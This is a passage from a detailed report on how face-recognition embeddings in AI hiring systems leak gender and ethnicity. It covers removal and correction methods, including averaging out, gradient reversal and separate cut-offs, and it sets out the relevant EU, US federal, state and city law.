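This makes removal easier in one respect. A recognition system can't remove gender completely without making mistakes about identity, because identity determines recorded gender. A scoring model doesn't have this limit. PCA brought gender prediction close to chance only when verification accuracy fell to 5.1%, which makes the embedding useless for recognition but not necessarily for scoring. In the extreme case, the vendor could give every candidate the same embedding, which is the same as leaving the picture out.

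If the vendor also checks identities, it should use the unaltered embedding for that. At a TEMPER setting with 57.0% gender leakage, the system wrongly rejected 7.8% of genuine matches for women and 4.5% for men, up from 2.3% overall before removal.

#### Measurements on other tasks

Morales and colleagues tested whether removing gender interferes with judging attractiveness from pictures. In their training data, 70% of the people labelled attractive were women, and 70% of the others were men. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women, a classifier using ordinary embeddings recognised 92.6% of the attractive women but only 62.6% of the attractive men. After gender removal, the figures were 81.4% and 87.5%, so the gap shrank from 30 points to 6 and now favoured men. Overall accuracy rose from 74.3% to 77.7%. Removal can therefore improve accuracy when the training data are biased and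 the test data are not, although this experiment tested judgments of attractiveness, not merit.

Removing group information can make a model much less accurate when the groups really differ in what it is supposed to predict. He et al. tried to remove information about whether a patient had a chest tube from a model that detected air around a lung in chest X-rays. About 88% of the images with a tube showed the condition, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, the AUROC of a linear model for the condition fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while that of a neural network fell only from 0.918 to 0.897.

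A small calculation, adapted from their proof, shows what could go wrong in hiring. Suppose 60% of the women and 40% of the men in a pool are suitable for a job. A linear score based on the face is higher by d, on average, for suitable people than for unsuitable people of the same gender. Let u be the average score of unsuitable people. LEACE forces men and women to have the same average score:

u(women) + 0.6d = u(men) + 0.4d

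So u(women) is 0.2d lower than u(men), and a woman scores 0.2d lower than an equally suitable man. Removing gender has penalized the group with the larger share of suitable people. If the same share of men and women is suitable, there is no penalty.

He and colleagues avoid this by equalising the group averages separately among people with and without the outcome of interest. On the X-rays, this variant recovered about three quarters of the linear model's loss. Its serious drawback in hiring is that the vendor has to know who is suitable when fitting it. If the vendor uses biased ratings to decide who is suitable, the method will preserve the difference between men and women that goes with those ratings, including the bias.

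#### Job-related information

In the closest measurement from hiring, Booth and colleagues found that their models agreed less with the raters after gendered features were removed. This doesn't show how much accuracy the models would lose in predicting job performance, and the features were not face embeddings. Öztürk, Morales, He and their colleagues didn't test hiring.

A vendor could measure how much predictive accuracy is lost by extending the earlier test against job performance to compare the merits alone, the merits with the unaltered embedding, and the merits with the altered embedding. If the altered embedding adds no accuracy to the merits alone, the vendor can drop the picture, which removes all leakage from the face without making the predictions less accurate.

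### Checking a removal claim

A buyer should accept a vendor's claim to have removed gender or ethnicity only if the evidence meets these conditions:

1. The tester trained new probes after the removal method was finished. In one variant of TEMPER, the classifier used in training predicted gender with at most 51.8% accuracy, while a newly trained neural network reached at least 62.2% on the same embeddings.
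2. The probes include several nonlinear ones, at least as flexible as the scoring model, and they work well on the unaltered embeddings. A badly trained probe can make leakage disappear. One neural network in the 2026 study labelled every face male and scored 50.0%, but a better-trained one reached 70.4%.
3. The results hold on a second dataset and for people whom neither the removal method nor the probes have met. At least one test should train the probes on pictures like those of the employer's own candidates.
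4. The method does better than plain dimension reduction. The vendor should report the leakage of PCA with the same number of dimensions, and also with fewer. If PCA removes as much and keeps as much useful information, the more complicated method has no advantage.
5. The test includes enough people to detect leakage. With 250 men and 250 women, a probe's balanced accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points at chance level, so a result of 53% would not settle anything. Several pictures of the same person don't count as several people.
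6. The vendor tested gender and ethnicity on the same altered embedding, the one that the scoring model actually receives. Separate versions that each hide one attribute don't show that a single version hides both.

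## Correcting the labels, the scoring model or the selection

Instead of changing the embedding, a vendor can also drop the picture, collect better ratings, train the scoring model differently, or adjust who gets selected. Only better ratings remove the cause of the bias. The other remedies stop the model from acting on biased ratings or compensate for the result, and most need data on candidates' gender or ethnicity.

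### Leaving the face out

A vendor can drop the picture and retrain the model without any data on gender or ethnicity, and the face can then no longer affect a score. The vendor loses any valid information the face adds, which was little or nothing in the interview studies.

Bias still comes through voice, text and merits such as career breaks. Even biographies without names or pronouns would pass on about a quarter or more of a penalty in the ratings.

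Removing every proxy isn't practical. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020) examined inputs like those in US pretrial risk scores, such as age, current charge and past convictions, in 264,379 New York City cases. Every input correlated with race, so a rule against correlated inputs would have excluded them all. In hiring, education and work experience would probably correlate with race too.

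### Better ratings

If the ratings are fair and the other inputs capture merit well, inferring gender from the face does not help a model predict the ratings. In the 2023 version of FairCVtest, Peña and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.019 between men's and women's scores after training on unbiased ratings, compared with 0.320 after training on biased ones.

Training raters can make their ratings fairer. Booth and colleagues trained theirs for one to two hours, during which they defined hireability, went through the rating scale, rated practice interviews and discussed their disagreements. By the standard formula, doubling the usual four raters per interview would have raised the reliability of their average rating from 0.67 to about 0.80. But averaging more ratings cancels only the raters' individual errors. If most raters mark women down, the penalty remains in the average, and a model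 can learn it more easily because the average is less noisy.

Another way is to have people rate a transcript without seeing or hearing the candidate. These raters can't react to a face, although the words may still suggest the candidate's gender. They also can't judge anything that shows only in the recording, such as composure. The vendor can do this for past candidates only if it kept the recordings or transcripts.

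Before replacing all its ratings, a vendor could have a sample of candidates rated both in the usual way and from transcripts. If women's usual ratings fall further below their transcript ratings than men's do, the raters probably penalised women for something they saw or heard. The vendor would need roughly 250 men and 250 women for an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of 0.2 standard deviations, if the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 0.8. A significant result could still reflect a relevant skill that the transcript doesn't show.

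### Averaging out gender or ethnicity

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed a two-step remedy in which the vendor gives the model everyone's gender during training. In the earlier example, raters judged merit M correctly and then subtracted a penalty d from every woman's rating, so the past rating was T = M − dG, where G is 1 for women and 0 for men.

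1. Train the model on merit, the face and gender. The best prediction is now M − dG. The gender field accounts for the whole penalty, so the face has nothing left to explain and gets no weight.
2. When scoring new candidates, replace G with the share of women, π, for everyone. The score is M − dπ. If d is 0.5 and half the candidates are women, everyone loses 0.25 and the ranking depends only on merit.

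The method works with any kind of model that predicts ratings. If x stands for all of a candidate's inputs except gender, then

score = π·E[T | x, woman] + (1 − π)·E[T | x, man]

A model without the gender field implicitly computes the same sum, but with π replaced by p, the probability that this candidate is a woman. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* explains that replacing p with a fixed share breaks the link between the candidate's other inputs and the protected attribute.

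In this simple example, the result ranks candidates exactly as a model without the picture would. Averaging out therefore justifies keeping the face only if the face adds something valid. Its bigger advantage is that it deals with text, voice and merits at the same time. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* illustrates this with an invented dataset of 100 defendants. A criminal record raised the predicted risk of missing a court date by 71 percentage points when the model had no race field, and by 54 points when it had one. The other 17 points had come from the record acting as a proxy for race.

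#### Results on real data

The same study applied the method to the New York cases, in which 76% of the defendants were Black. If the courts released the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, 63.6% of those released would be Black under a model that used race, 69.5% if the race field was deleted, and 70.4% with averaging out. Deleting the field therefore produced most of the increase, probably because the remaining inputs were fairly weak proxies for race. When a face reveals gender with 90% accuracy, deleting the gender field removes only 36% of the penalty, which leaves much more for averaging out to remove.

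Averaging out made the New York predictions slightly less accurate. IZA World of Labor (2021) describes the same trade-off for models that profile job seekers. In hiring, a drop in accuracy may be harmless if the vendor measured accuracy against biased ratings.

#### When averaging out fails

**The face reveals gender too well.** If an embedding identified gender perfectly, the face and the gender field would contain the same information, and training could attach the penalty to either. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* notes that identical inputs are equally useful for prediction. Ridge regression, a common method that keeps weights small, would split the penalty equally between them, so half of it would stay with the face after averaging. If the score is a weighted sum, the vendor can avoid this by leaving the gender field's weight unrestricted, so that training uses that field first.

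Neural networks have no equally simple fix. To compute the average, the model has to predict how raters would have treated a person with the same face but the opposite entry in the gender field, and the training data may contain hardly any such people. Altenburger and Ho's *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement* examines Pope and Sydnor's method for food-safety inspections and finds that it may be of limited use when groups have distinct inputs, because the model has to extrapolate, and that common machine-learning techniques make this worse. Face embeddings are a clear example of such inputs. After averaging, a vendor should therefore swap embeddings between men and women, as in an audit, to check that the face no longer causes the penalty.

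**The penalty depends on other inputs.** Suppose merit is education plus experience, but raters count only half of a woman's experience. The averaged model then counts three quarters of everyone's experience. A candidate with 0.4 for education and 0.8 for experience has a merit of 1.2 and should rank above a candidate with 0.75 for education and 0.4 for experience, whose merit is 1.15. The averaged model scores them 1.0 and 1.05, so the second candidate ranks higher.

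*Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2018) gives a condition that rules this out for a closely related method, which sets everyone's gender field to the same value. The condition is that the model first combines all the other inputs into one number, and gender acts only on that number. It fails here because gender changes the weight given to experience.

If the vendor knows that raters judged men fairly, it can score everyone as if they were men, which restores the right order in this example. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* tested a version that learns only from White defendants, which gave almost the same result for New York as averaging out (70.3%). With faces, a model trained only on men would have to score women's faces without any in its training data.

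Averaging out gender does not remove a penalty against a group the vendor did not record. If raters also marked down candidates over 50 and the vendor has no ages, that penalty stays in place because the face can still reveal age. The same happens if raters penalise darker skin among people with the same recorded ethnicity.

Averaging out removes any difference in ratings between men and women with the same recorded merits, even one that reflects a real skill missing from the form. It does not remove differences in the recorded merits. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* stresses that avoiding proxies is a different aim from giving groups equal outcomes. A system can therefore avoid proxies and still fail the four-fifths rule.

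#### Incomplete records

The vendor needs the gender or ethnicity of past candidates but not of new ones, and partial records can be enough. *A multi-task network approach* describes a neural network that makes a separate prediction for each group and also learns to predict the group where the record is missing. On synthetic insurance data with complete records, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network. When many records were missing, it was much more accurate than a network trained only on the complete ones.

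Without any gender records, the vendor could use the face as a stand-in for gender during training. Suppose the face reveals gender with 90% accuracy and the text with 75%, with independent errors. A model trained without the picture passes on 25% of the penalty through the text. If the vendor trains on both and then averages each candidate's score over everyone's faces, the text passes on only about 11%, because the model attributed most of the penalty to the face during training. This is only a calculation and would need testing on real candidates.

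### Training against a gender classifier

Gradient reversal is meant to remove information about gender from the scoring model's hidden layers. The network has a shared part that processes the inputs, followed by one branch that predicts the rating and another that predicts gender.

A network learns by computing how a small change in each of its constants would affect the error (the gradient), then moving every constant in the direction that reduces the error. The gender branch learns in this way to predict gender as well as it can. But when its gradient passes back into the shared part, the software flips the sign, so the shared part changes in the direction that makes gender harder to predict. In effect, the shared part minimises

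rating error − λ × gender error

A larger λ puts more emphasis on hiding gender. The vendor needs gender labels for training but can discard the gender branch before scoring anyone.

#### The July 2026 study of text embeddings

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested gradient reversal with nine text embedding models on the FairCVtest profiles. They used merits and biographies but no faces, and trained on gender-biased scores. The table shows their results averaged over the nine models. "Qualified" means in the top 100 by unbiased score.

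| Biographies | Training | Selection ratio, top 100 | Qualified men found | Qualified women found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 0.28 | 93% | 40% |
| Original | Gradient reversal | 0.55 | 91% | 61% |
| Without explicit gender words | Ordinary | 0.75 | 82% | 66% |
| Without explicit gender words | Gradient reversal | 0.76 | 88% | 69% |

On the original biographies, gradient reversal improved the selection ratio for all nine models, but no ratio rose above 0.70. Deleting the gender words worked better. With those words removed, gradient reversal raised the ratio for five models, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that gradient reversal can complement cleaning the text but can't replace it.

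Some of the improvement may come from tuning rather than gradient reversal. On the original biographies, the models with gradient reversal also predicted the biased scores more accurately than the ordinary models did in eight of nine cases, although hiding gender should make those scores harder to predict. The procedure for choosing settings could accept a less accurate model if it was fairer, and this may have affected the ordinary models more.

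The study provides no direct evidence about faces. Recognition embeddings reveal gender about as clearly as the original biographies did, and faces have no equivalent of the explicit gender words that can be deleted from text. If the results apply to faces at all, the second row of the table is probably the better guide, and its ratio of 0.55 is far below four fifths. As with removal methods, a vendor should also train a new probe on the finished network.

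#### A version for faces without gender labels

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey, describes a related method for recorded interviews called face decorrelation. It trains the scoring network so that its hidden layer contains as little information as possible about the candidate's face recognition embedding. Because that embedding contains information about gender and ethnicity, this should hide them too, and the vendor needs no labels for either. According to the survey, classifiers could predict gender and ethnicity from the resulting hidden layer about as well as from one trained with those labels to hide them. The method may also discard useful information that correlates with appearance.

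### Adjusting the selection

The last remedy keeps the biased scores but gives each group its own cut-off. In the earlier example with a penalty of 0.5 and a face that reveals gender with 90% accuracy, a single cut-off of 0.61 selected 24.4% of men and 15.6% of women. Cut-offs of 0.76 for men and 0.44 for women select 20% of each. The average merit of those selected rises slightly, from 1.37 to 1.39 standard deviations above the mean, because most of the women who gain a place have higher merit than the men who lose one.

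An employer can also set a looser constraint, such as a selection ratio of at least 0.8. It would then select about 22.2% of men and 17.8% of women.

Equal rates don't make the scores fair to individuals. The model takes 0.45 off everyone it classifies as a woman and 0.05 off everyone else, and it misclassifies one person in ten.

| Candidate | Merit needed with one cut-off | Merit needed with separate cut-offs |
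|---|---|---|
| Man, classified as a man | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Man, classified as a woman | 1.06 | 1.21 |
| Woman, classified as a woman | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| Woman, classified as a man | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The employer also has to know every new candidate's group. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) points out that this kind of adjustment is impossible if the attribute isn't available at the time of the decision. Some applicants will decline to state their gender or ethnicity, and guessing it from the photograph would mean deliberately classifying them by their faces.

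Booth and colleagues instead adjusted the inputs, measuring every feature relative to the average for the candidate's gender. This made gender harder to predict from the voice and visual features but not from the words. The method also requires knowing each candidate's gender.

#### The objection about equal treatment

Separate cut-offs treat individuals differently because of their group. If a man and a woman both score 0.6, the employer might interview only the woman. Many people find that unfair whatever the purpose, and US law forbids some forms of it in hiring.

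But equal scores don't mean equal merit when the scores are biased. In this example, a typical man with a score of 0.6 has a merit of 0.65, while a typical woman with that score has a merit of 1.05. The model had already treated them differently, and the separate cut-offs partly undo this. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues more generally that designers have to take protected characteristics into account to prevent bias, because hiding them from a model doesn't stop discriminatory effects and makes bias harder to detect.

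This reply is convincing only if the gap in scores is due to bias. If women's average merit for some job really were half a standard deviation lower and the scores measured it correctly, selecting 20% of each group would require a merit of 0.84 from men and only 0.34 from women. The reply also doesn't help the misclassified man, who was already at a disadvantage and now faces a higher cut-off. When averaging out works, it removes the penalty from each score, which avoids both the separate cut-offs and the misclassified man's disadvantage.

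### The remedies compared

"Accuracy" in the table means how well the scores predict merit, which can rise even as agreement with past ratings falls.

| Remedy | Data needed | Effect on the group gap | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the face out | None | Removes the part that comes through the face; text, voice and merits still pass on bias | Loses only what the face validly adds |
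| Better ratings | New ratings; gender or ethnicity only for checking | Removes the bias to the extent that the new ratings are fair | Usually improves, but transcripts hide some relevant behaviour |
| Averaging out | Gender or ethnicity of at least some past candidates | Removes the gap at equal merits if the face and the group field can be separated; leaves gaps in merit | Improves if the gap was bias; falls if it reflected an unrecorded skill |
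| Gradient reversal | Gender or ethnicity of past candidates | Reduces it; the average ratio rose from 0.28 to 0.55 on original biographies | Found more qualified women in the text study; untested there on faces |
| Group-specific cut-offs | Gender or ethnicity of every new candidate | Can produce any chosen selection ratio | Improves slightly in the example; falls if the groups really differ in merit |

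## What the law allows

US law bans separate hiring cut-offs by race or sex, and EU law bans scoring a candidate's emotions from their face. The law on face embeddings is less clear, because many of the relevant rules depend on a system's purpose, and an embedding can reveal ethnicity even if nobody intended it to.

Suppose the hotel chain Dana applied to switches to recorded interviews. It buys a product that transcribes each candidate's answers, uses a pretrained recognition network to turn the video into a 512-number embedding, and combines the transcript and embedding into one score. The chain invites the highest scorers to meet a manager. It could probably use this product in most of the places discussed here, but it would need written consent in Illinois and Maryland and, to be safe, explicit consent in the EU and the UK. It could also be liable for discrimination if the scores put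 women or an ethnic group at a disadvantage without good reason.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has since 2 February 2025 banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies both to vendors that sell such systems and to employers that use them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

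The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret "workplace" to include job candidates and list emotion recognition during recruitment as a prohibited use. Detecting that a candidate is smiling is not emotion recognition, but inferring from the smile that the candidate is happy is. A vendor may therefore measure raised cheeks and lip corners, as long as the measurements aren't used to infer an emotion, even one labelled an "attitude". The ban covers only inferences from biometric data such as the face, voice or posture, so it doesn't apply to a system that infers mood from a transcript.

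On this reading, a vendor can't use the emotion classifiers described earlier, even if their outputs only feed the scoring model and no recruiter sees them. It also can't use a multimodal model to judge from video frames how enthusiastic the candidate is. Personality is not an emotion, so the ban may not cover a system that derives a personality profile directly from a face, but it does cover one that derives the profile from "happy" and "angry" scores.

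The hotel chain's product is probably lawful on this point, because neither its recognition network nor its scoring model identifies an emotion. This is less certain if the vendor has fine-tuned the network on emotional expressions, as one of the successful teams in the First Impressions challenge did. A footnote in the guidelines also suggests that selling a system merely capable of inferring emotions may break the rule, so a vendor would be safer removing such a feature than switching it off.

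### The EU's ban on sorting people by race

The AI Act also bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, sexual orientation, sex life, religion, philosophical convictions, politics or whether they belong to a trade union. Gender is not on the list, so this ban does not apply to gender leakage.

Leakage of race is a harder case, but an embedding that merely contains information about race seems to fall outside the ban. The Act defines biometric categorisation by its purpose, which is to assign people to categories, and the European Commission applies the ban only to systems whose objective is to infer one of the listed traits. The product's objective is to rank candidates, and it doesn't report anyone's race. One could still argue that it infers race. If past raters penalised Black candidates, the scoring model lowers a score according to how likely the face is to belong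 to a Black person, which requires extracting this information from the embedding.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) support the same reading. Under these guidelines, a system falls into the neighbouring category of biometric categorisation that is high-risk but not banned only if it outputs the sensitive trait. However, *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines on the bans are not binding and that each system needs its own assessment, so a court could read the ban more broadly.

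The ban has a clearer effect on some of the remedies. An employer that guessed every new candidate's race from the video to apply separate cut-offs would be categorising individuals for the forbidden purpose. But the ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and one of the Commission's examples is labelling meant to prevent a biased algorithm from giving an ethnic group fewer invitations to job interviews. An auditor's labelling of past candidates' pictures to compare selection rates seems to fit this exemption well.

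### High-risk duties from December 2027

The AI Act classes systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk, so they are legal but carry extra duties. The hotel chain's product almost certainly belongs in this class. Under the draft guidelines, a system qualifies if it appreciably influences who gets the job, even if it doesn't make the decision. One example is a system that scores applicants' spoken answers, possibly from video, and ranks the applicants for interviews. The Act exempts some systems that perform only minor tasks, but never those that profile people.

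The draft guidelines exclude biometric verification from the high-risk class for remote identification if its sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A vendor that also fed the stored template into the scoring model could no longer claim that this was its sole purpose.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other uses on the same list. Systems already on the market by the new date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor that launches its product in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers without meeting these duties. It is debatable whether retraining the scoring model on new ratings counts as a significant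 change.

Once the duties apply, the vendor must manage the system's risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible, and examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The employer must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs, and tell candidates that it is in use. The Act sets no maximum for leakage or minimum for the selection ratio, so vendors will have to choose and defend their own tests.

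Some notice rules already apply. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Act's transparency duties start on 2 August 2026. They are meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with an AI system, which matters if a synthetic interviewer asks the questions.

### Data on ethnicity for bias tests

An employer that wants to test for ethnic bias needs to know candidates' ethnicity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, normally forbids processing such data. The 2026 regulation added an exception to the AI Act, Article 4a, which lets vendors and employers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary. Its conditions include the following:

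- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The data have strong security, including pseudonyms in place of names, and only authorised people can see them.
- Nobody passes the data to other parties or gives them access.
- The holder deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The holder records why it needed the data.

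The condition about other parties could complicate audits, because the vendor usually has the model while the employer has the candidates' records. The simplest solution may be for the vendor to supply the scoring software and the employer to run the tests. An outside auditor would need legal advice on whether it counts as another party. The deletion rule also makes it harder to repeat the same audit every year.

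Averaging out ethnicity seems to fit the exception fairly well, because the vendor needs only past candidates' ethnicity and uses it to correct a bias. Group-specific cut-offs are much harder to justify under it, because the employer would use each new candidate's ethnicity to make a hiring decision. Gender is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so testing for gender bias does not require Article 4a, although the ordinary privacy rules still apply.

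The exception is deliberately narrow. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended that this kind of processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary and subject to robust safeguards, according to National Law Review. Employers don't have to use the exception, and the article expressly creates no duty for them to look for bias.

### Whether the GDPR treats an embedding as sensitive

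*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the Act leaves the GDPR unchanged apart from this exception and one other. Until December 2027, the GDPR is likely to be a bigger obstacle for the hotel chain than the AI Act.

The GDPR restricts two kinds of data that matter here. One is biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely. An identity check clearly falls under this. The scoring model arguably does not, because it uses the embedding to score people and not to identify them. (The AI Act's definition of biometric data is broader and doesn't mention identification, so an embedding can be biometric data under the Act without being sensitive data under the GDPR.)

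The GDPR also treats data that reveal racial or ethnic origin as sensitive. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that data can be sensitive even if they reveal a protected trait only indirectly, as a partner's name could reveal someone's sexual orientation. Öztürk and colleagues predicted ethnicity from unaltered embeddings with about 90% balanced accuracy, which is a strong argument for treating embeddings as sensitive too. The counterargument is that ordinary photographs also often reveal ethnicity, and the GDPR's preamble says that processing photographs should not always count as processing sensitive data. A cautious employer would assume that embeddings are sensitive.

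The hotel chain would then need an exception, most likely the candidate's explicit consent. Consent has to be free, which is doubtful if candidates think they must agree to get the job. The chain would have to offer an assessment that doesn't use the face and give candidates who choose it the same chance. But if that assessment works equally well, the chain will struggle to explain why it needs the face at all, because the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. In the interviews that Booth and colleagues studied, adding data on voice, face and body to what candidates said hardly improved the predictions.

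The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes on its own and that affect people significantly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if whoever receives the score relies heavily on it. A recruiter who simply approves the highest-scoring candidates may therefore not be involved enough to avoid the restriction.

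EU discrimination law also applies, even if the AI Act's dates change. It prohibits practices that look neutral but put one sex or an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. It has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

### US federal law

Title VII prohibits employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of one of these traits, and disparate impact, which means using a practice that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification, even if no one intended it.

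If the vendor had put a gender field into the model, or chosen the embedding to stand in for one, the hotel chain could face a claim of disparate treatment. A separate scoring network for each gender, like the ones behind the Photo Big 5, would be risky for the same reason. Unintended leakage is more likely to lead to a claim of disparate impact, which has three steps:

1. The candidates show that a particular practice causes a substantial difference in selection rates.
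2. The employer has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If it succeeds, the candidates can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served its needs with less impact.

Face embeddings are hard to defend at the last two steps because none of the studies described earlier showed that face-based scores predict job performance, and leaving out the picture is an obvious alternative.

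#### How much the four-fifths rule counts

The four-fifths rule is relevant to the first step but doesn't settle it. The rule comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, not from Title VII itself. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices described it as no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. Courts often look at statistical significance instead, so a ratio of 0.85 among 20,000 applicants may support a claim, while a ratio of 0.75 among 40 may prove nothing. If the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) goes ahead with its plan to rescind the guidelines, employers will lose a familiar benchmark, but candidates could still argue disparate impact.

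#### The federal government's retreat

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The EEOC then decided to close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September 2025. In June 2026, the Justice Department went further, issuing an opinion that the guidelines' interpretation of Title VII was unconstitutional.

None of this binds the courts or prevents candidates from suing. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Candidates still have to file a charge with the EEOC first, but they can go to court once it issues a right-to-sue notice. They will have to do more of the investigation themselves, which is hard when only the vendor knows what goes into the score.

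#### The ban on adjusting scores

Since 1991, Title VII has also prohibited employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The hotel chain's interview would probably count as such a test, which would make group-specific cut-offs illegal even when they only correct a bias in the scores. Measuring each feature relative to the average for the candidate's gender, as Booth and colleagues did, would also be risky, because it changes the inputs according to the candidate's gender.

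Averaging out and removal methods are easier to defend, because they treat every new candidate the same way regardless of gender. A court might still object if an employer made such a change after seeing which candidates would lose. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because almost no Black candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. A vendor should therefore test and correct its model before an employer uses it on actual applicants.

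### State and city laws

Several US states and New York City have rules that are more specific than Title VII. The table shows what they would require of the hotel chain.

| Law | Applies from | Notice or consent | Testing and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | 2020 | Explanation before the interview, and consent | Report on race and ethnicity if AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview |
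| Illinois, Biometric Information Privacy Act | 2008 | Written notice and written release | Public policy on keeping and destroying the data |
| Illinois, Human Rights Act as amended | January 2026 | Notice that the employer uses AI | No set test, but discriminatory effects are illegal |
| Maryland, law on facial recognition in interviews | October 2020 | Signed waiver | None |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | 2023 | Notice at least ten business days before use | Yearly independent bias audit with a public summary |
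| California, civil rights regulations | October 2025 | None specific to AI | No set test; four years of records |
| California, privacy regulations | January 2027 | Notice before use and, with exceptions, a right to opt out | Risk assessment |

#### Illinois and Maryland

Illinois's video interview law requires employers to explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses. A notice that mentions only "communication skills" would probably not be enough for a product that also analyzes the candidate's face. If a candidate asks, the employer must delete their videos within 30 days.

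The Biometric Information Privacy Act is the more expensive law to break. It covers scans of "face geometry", and people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Vendors sometimes argue that their software doesn't identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California accepted a version of this argument for numerical face signatures that could not be used to identify people. The argument is much weaker for a recognition embedding, which is designed to tell people apart. It may be stronger for measurements of muscle movements.

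Maryland prohibits employers from using a facial recognition service to create a "facial template" during an interview unless the candidate signs a waiver. The law defines the template as a machine-readable pattern of facial features, which describes an embedding well. A vendor could argue that the law doesn't apply because it doesn't use the network to recognise anyone, but the hotel chain has little reason to rely on that argument when a waiver takes one signature.

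#### New York City

Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to calculate selection ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. It doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool.

For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can understate bias when an employer picks only the top candidates. In the earlier example with a penalty of 0.5 and a 90% readout of gender, the selection ratio was 0.64 when the employer took the top 20%. With the same scores, 56.3% of men and 43.7% of women are above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.78.

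The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers can claim that theirs do neither. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

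#### California and Colorado

California's civil rights regulations mention systems that analyse facial expressions in online interviews. Their definition of a proxy, a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, could cover an embedding. The regulations don't require bias testing, but they make the quality and results of any testing relevant if a candidate sues, so an employer that never tested its system would have a weaker defence. The state's separate privacy regulations apply only to businesses above a certain size, and mainly to technology that replaces or largely replaces human decisions.

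Colorado's law has been the least stable. In 2024 the state passed a broad AI act that required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. The legislature later postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. A narrower law passed in May 2026, Senate Bill 26-189, appears to have replaced the act before it took effect, starting on 1 January 2027 and placing more emphasis on notice, explanations and human review. Employers hiring in Colorado should check the current statute before planning around either version.

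### Legal cases about candidates' faces

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, filed a complaint about HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. It argued that the company's facial analysis was unfair and that its claim not to use facial recognition was deceptive. HireVue announced just over a year later that it was dropping visual analysis, but a complaint doesn't establish that a company broke the law.

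In *Deyerler v. HireVue*, job applicants sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law, alleging that HireVue had collected their facial geometry from video interviews without the required notice and consent. In February 2024, a federal court in Chicago allowed most of the case to continue. At that stage a court decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, so the ruling doesn't establish that HireVue's software scanned face geometry. A company that withdraws a feature can still be liable for interviews conducted before the withdrawal.

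In *Baker v. CVS Health*, an applicant sued under a Massachusetts law against lie detectors, alleging that CVS had used HireVue interviews and software from Affectiva, an emotion-recognition company, to judge candidates' integrity from their expressions, eye contact and voice. A federal court refused to dismiss the case in February 2024, and the parties later settled, so no court decided whether such software is a lie detector. Employers can therefore face claims under a law decades older than the technology, especially if the vendor advertises that its software can detect honesty.

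Vendors may be liable along with their customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let applicants sue a software company as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools, though the case doesn't concern faces.

### The United Kingdom

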